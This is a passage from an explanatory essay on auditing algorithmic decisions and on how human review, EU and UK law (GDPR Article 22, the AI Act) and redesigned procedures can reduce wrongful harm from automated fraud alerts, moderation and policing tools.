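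A platform can report high accuracy and still miss many violations. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's accuracy as 100% after rounding, but its recall, the share of violations that its moderation systems detected, as 52%. Accuracy stays high because nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so large that YouTube may have calculated the two figures differently. Recall also depends on how a platform looks for the violations it missed, since counting only those that users report leaves out the rest.

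The people who judge the sample should not know what the detector or the first reviewer decided, because a label can sway them, as it did in the face-matching experiments. An auditor can arrange this by mixing removed posts with untouched ones and hiding the scores. The judges may also need evidence the first reviewer didn't have, such as the surrounding conversation or, for a fraud alert, weekly payslips.

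An audit of harm must also follow people after the decision. The auditor could contact a sample of users three months later and ask whether they got their accounts back, how long it took and what they lost in the meantime. A company that records only that an account was restored won't know that the owner had already lost clients. For alerts that reviewers dismissed, the auditor would check whether the feared harm occurred.

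Random checks can do harm. Rereading a public post doesn't hurt its author, but police can't stop random passers-by just to measure how many wanted people their cameras miss. A welfare agency could reduce the harm of checking a random selection of claims by continuing to pay people during the checks.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes even a careful audit can't establish whether a decision was right. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an organisation learns the outcome only if someone takes a particular action, such as granting a loan or searching a house. The cases with known outcomes may differ from the rest.

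Organisations make the problem worse when they treat an unexamined case as an innocent one. Suppose a welfare agency receives 10,000 claims from the north of a city and 10,000 from the south, and 5% of each are fraudulent. It investigates 1,000 northern claims and finds 50 frauds, then investigates 100 southern claims and finds five. If it records every uninvestigated claim as honest, its records will show ten times as much fraud in the north, and the agency will investigate even more northern claims if it follows a detector trained on these records.

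*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) mathematically analyses this kind of loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols. In the simplest model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crime in the other area goes unrecorded that day.

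If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should eventually divide the time equally between them, but the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the officer might end up spending 90% of the time in one area even though the crime rates are the same.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, all the patrols eventually go to one area. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would be about 48% to 52%. If the officer currently goes to B 60% of the time, B will produce about 62% of the new records:

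> (0.60 × 0.11) ÷ (0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.62

The new records raise B's share of the urn, so the officer visits B more often, and an even larger share of the records then comes from B. This continues until the officer no longer visits A.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most, 87 times as many as the seven in an area chosen at random. Yet estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the area with the most incidents. In proportion to drug use, that area should have received 61% of the patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol there.

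Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not police are nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports and discoveries equal weight would send about 54% of patrols to B, close to its fair share of 52%. With rates of 10% and 20%, B would receive about 73%, compared with a fair share of 67%. The distortion therefore grows with the difference between the areas' rates, which is when the police most need accurate predictions.

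One solution is to choose some patrols at random. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the crimes that police discover. If police spend 90% of their time in A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there, but only 10% of those in B. If the areas are equally dangerous and officers record 90 crimes in A and ten in B, nine remain for each after the correction. In the simulations, this brought the split close to the correct one, even for a version of PredPol, a commercial program that police have used.

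The model is much simpler than real policing. It assumes that crime rates stay the same however often police visit, whereas patrols may deter offenders. It also assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how many occur. If people in one area distrust the police and report less, the correction may not work. The model therefore shows how enforcement records can skew software that learns from them, but not how often this has happened in real cities.

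Unequal appeals could create a similar loop in content moderation. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, and successful appeals restore 500 posts in the first dialect but only 50 in the second. If the platform trains its next detector on the corrected records, 500 harmless posts in the first dialect will still count as violations, compared with 950 in the second. The new detector may then wrongly flag more posts in the second dialect. The platform could avoid this by training the detector on randomly audited posts, whose labels don't depend on who appealed.

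## Which rules and designs make review reduce harm?

Appeals and audits find mistakes after an organisation has acted. European law also tries to prevent some mistakes by limiting which decisions organisations may leave entirely to software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

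The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax evasion as areas where a law may authorise this. A government can therefore let software decide fraud cases, although under the preamble people should still be able to get an explanation, have a person intervene and challenge the decision.

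### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 can apply to a company that only supplies scores, even if its customers make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

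The lender did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, so she had nobody to question. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they don't invoke it. The law firm Michalsons notes that the German court still had to decide whether national law permitted the scoring.

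If officials uphold almost every fraud alert, a claimant could argue in the same way that the alert is the decision. But the SCHUFA case involved separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when an agency's staff review alerts from its own software. A high confirmation rate doesn't prove that staff are failing to check, either. The EDPS briefing cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which would be sensible if the recommendations were right that often. To judge whether police were checking properly, an auditor would need to know how often they followed wrong recommendations.

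In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian woman with a good credit score whose mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the automated check had used her data. An explanation like this helps people contest a decision, but they usually get it only after they have been refused.

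Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may leave most significant decisions to software if they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For many decisions, the guaranteed human check can now come afterwards, when the person may already have lost money. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

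### Two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for reviewers. Developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

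For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to work for the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. The article does not explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first one's answer. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate, so the protection may be missing where a false match can lead to an arrest.

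Article 26 separately bars police from relying solely on a face search of recorded images to make a decision with adverse legal effects. An officer who added a photo line-up might satisfy that rule but not Detroit's, which does not accept a line-up as corroboration.

The Act covers many of the benefit systems that governments use to look for fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of an AI tool that flags benefit applications for investigation, which is high-risk even if a case handler makes the decision, because the flag can lead to delay or suspension. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as those used by banks. A fixed calculation like Robodebt's income averaging may not count as AI, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated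 processing.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| AI system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including benefits and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
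| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

A benefits agency that introduces a detector in November 2027 could therefore use it for two years and nine months before it has to comply. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still being negotiated when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

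### Can a law require a check that people can't perform?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three kinds rely on people doing something they usually cannot do.

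Governments often introduce software because it predicts better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making the original prediction. Green cites evidence that people's overrides of algorithms tend to make the results worse. American judges, for example, often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can also increase people's trust in wrong answers.

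Green argues that requiring oversight can increase harm if it doesn't catch the errors, because it makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the face recognition system blamed its users. The police chief also blamed the investigators, although his department had chosen to use the system and he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

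In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the estimate. Green finds this contradictory, because the estimates can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

Strong evidence, including the face-matching experiments, shows that reviewers miss errors. It is harder to show that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad tools. In Green's examples, officials use human review to defend their systems, but we don't know how many of those systems they would have abandoned without that defence.

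Defenders of human oversight accept that it often fails but blame reviewers' working conditions. The EDPS briefing draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who name four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to disagree and intentions that fit the task. Robodebt's staff targets worked against the last condition. In Allegheny County, call screeners had records and some freedom to disagree, and they corrected many of the software's mistakes.

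The briefing also describes Laux's proposal to design institutions on the assumption that reviewers will fail. These institutions would rotate supervisors, have several people decide together, publish test results and let people challenge decisions in court.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that oversight cannot work, but the four conditions do not guarantee that it will. The professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment were free to disagree, and biased advice still influenced them. Defenders of oversight may also explain every failure afterwards by finding a missing condition. An agency can avoid this only by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch before relying on those reviewers.

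Green's alternative would make agencies do that. An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. Comparing two sets of wage records follows fixed rules, so software may do it well, but deciding whether someone meant to deceive requires judgement. The agency would then test how people use the software, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It could adopt the system only after the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the evidence. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly bars city departments from using surveillance technology without the council's approval.

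Testing would take time, and a useful detector might prevent no harm until it was finished. Officials may also be more careful in a laboratory than during a busy workday, so Green wants monitoring to continue after adoption. Public approval could make a poor tool seem legitimate, although the people approving it would have seen how often its reviewers fail.

### Comparing eight safeguards

An agency could test several changes to the way it handles alerts.

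| Safeguard | Stage it changes | Support for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Review | Experiments, with mixed results | More time per case |
| Blind second reviewer | Review | Experiments on how labels influence people, and calculation | More staff, more missed offenders |
| Test cases with known errors | Review | Research on training, and use in airports | Time spent on fake cases |
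| Required corroboration | Before action | Real cases | Investigators' time, more missed offenders |
| Reversible and graduated actions | Action | Calculation and real cases | Offenders keep money or access for longer |
| Reasons and notice before action | Before action | Reasoning and real cases | Offenders receive a warning |
| Cancellations that reach everyone | Action and consequences | Reasoning and real cases | Record-keeping, extra checks |
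| Automatic suspension | The whole process | Reasoning | Offenders missed during a pause |

Only the changes to review have experimental support, and some of that support is indirect. The case for the others rests on reasoning and on what happened when organisations didn't have them.

**Judging before seeing the machine's answer** prevents a reviewer from just copying it. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, but the participants in Mueller's face-matching study also answered first and still did worse than the software. In a fraud queue, a reviewer knows that the detector has flagged every claim, so the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims as well as hide the score. Adding one unflagged claim for every flagged one would double the reviewers' workload, but if the agency chose the unflagged claims at random, they would also help it estimate how much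 fraud the detector misses.

**A blind second reviewer** judges the case without knowing what the first one decided. Suppose the agency acts only if both uphold the alert. If each upholds 40% of false alerts, like the trusting reviewer in the earlier fraud example, and their errors are unrelated, both will uphold 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will uphold 28%. They would still uphold 98% of true alerts, compared with 99% for one reviewer. Two strict reviewers would uphold only 81% of true alerts, compared with 90% for one, so a second reviewer is most useful where reviewers are too trusting. It helps little if both see the same misleading picture, as Nadia's reviewer did.

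**Test cases** show whether reviewers are paying attention. The EDPS briefing says airports insert fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. It also cites research in which letting people experience a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", or deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to see how they respond.

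An agency that tests its reviewers with planted claims would need to include honest ones that look suspicious, because planting only fraudulent claims might train staff to see fraud everywhere. If reviewers judged 30 of 100 of these honest claims to be fraudulent, they would probably confirm between 20% and 40% of false alerts, a rate the agency might not be able to estimate any other way. But test cases reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to include, and the agency has to remove the planted claims before anyone acts on them.

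**Requiring corroboration** can protect people even if reviewers are poor at spotting errors. For example, an employment check cleared thousands of British families. The rule needs to specify what counts as independent evidence. Some offences leave no such evidence, so the rule will also protect some offenders.

**Reversible and graduated actions** limit the damage from mistakes that reach this stage, and under the threshold formula, weaker evidence can justify a milder action. Repaying a stopped benefit later may not undo the harm. If the agency keeps paying during the review and recovers any overpayment afterwards, the state, rather than the claimant, has to wait for money it is owed.

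**Reasons and notice** let people supply evidence the agency lacks. The notice has to identify the suspicious fact, because "we are reviewing your claim" gives an innocent person nothing to answer. Notice can also do harm, as Michigan's questionnaires did, when it goes to an old address and the agency treats silence as an admission. Advance notice is unsuitable where it would let a suspect hide money or evidence, as in some money-laundering cases.

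The safety staff's decision to cancel the alert would have protected Taki Allen in Maryland if it had reached the police. One solution is to record everyone who receives an alert so that they can also be sent any cancellation. The record would miss anyone a recipient tells by phone, so officers should also have to confirm that an alert is still valid before they act. Waiting for confirmation in an emergency could lead to deaths, so the rule would need an exception for cases where nobody can be reached quickly.

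**Automatic suspension** requires the agency to decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and the ICO suggests returning to manual review when results fall below a set standard. A fixed limit makes it harder for managers to excuse bad results. Random audits are a better trigger than successful appeals, because the number of successful appeals also depends on how many people complain.

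### A benefits system before and after redesign

In an invented example, a welfare agency checks 200,000 claims a year, 2,000 of which are fraudulent. Its AI detector flags 1,600 of the fraudulent claims and 7,920 honest ones.

Omar is one of the honest claimants. He lost his job in January and began claiming in March, but his employer mistakenly dated his last wages to March. The agency stops his benefit on the day of the alert and sends a form to his old address. Thirty days later, a caseworker who can see his high fraud score reviews the file. Because Omar has not replied, she upholds the alert, and he receives a debt and a penalty. The housing office, which also received the alert, stops his rent subsidy. Caseworkers in this system uphold 95% of true alerts and 40% of false ones.

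Under the new procedure, the agency first checks other payroll and tax records, which clears half of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones. This check doesn't clear Omar, because his employer made the same mistake in those records. The agency then writes to him about the March wages and keeps paying him. When he doesn't answer, someone phones him, and he sends his dismissal letter. Two caseworkers read the file separately without seeing the score, and both clear him. The agency tells the housing office, which would have had to confirm the alert anyway before stopping his subsidy.

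Suppose two caseworkers review each remaining alert along with the claimant's reply. Each caseworker upholds 20% of the false alerts and 90% of the true ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The agency demands money only if both uphold the alert. The table also shows what some of the changes would achieve alone.

| Design | Honest claimants given a debt | Fraudulent claims found | Days without benefit for honest claimants during review |
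|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3,168 | 1,520 | 237,600 |
| Blind second caseworker only | about 1,740 | about 1,460 | 237,600 |
| Records check before suspension only | 1,584 | 1,444 | 118,800 |
| Continued payment during review only | 3,168 | 1,520 | 0 |
| Full redesign | about 320 | about 1,270 | 0 |

The redesign cuts wrongful debts by 90% without changing the detector. Continuing payments during review prevents all the hardship in that period, but doesn't reduce the number of wrongful debts. Adding a second caseworker alone doesn't prevent that hardship, because the agency has already stopped the payments before the second review.

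The redesigned system misses about 255 more frauds, which would cost about €765,000 at €3,000 each. Paying 1,600 fraudulent claimants for another month at €800 each would cost €1.28 million, part of which the agency could recover. If the extra review work cost €265,000, the total would be about €2.3 million a year, or roughly €800 for each wrongful debt avoided. In return, 7,920 honest claimants would no longer go without a month's benefit.

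These results depend on the assumed 20%, so the agency would need a pilot before relying on it. It could send a random half of the alerts through the new procedure and have independent investigators check a sample from each half. Afterwards, it could plant test cases and audit 100 randomly chosen debts every quarter. If the system worked as planned, about 20 of those debts would be wrong. Suppose the agency suspended new debts whenever an audit found 33 or more wrong ones. Chance alone would cause a suspension in well under 1% of audits, but if the true error rate doubled to 40%, more than 90% of audits would cause one.

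Managers who judged the redesign by the number of debts issued would probably think it had failed, because the agency would issue about 1,580 a year instead of 4,688. But more than nine in ten of the debts it no longer issued would have been charged to honest people who didn't owe them.
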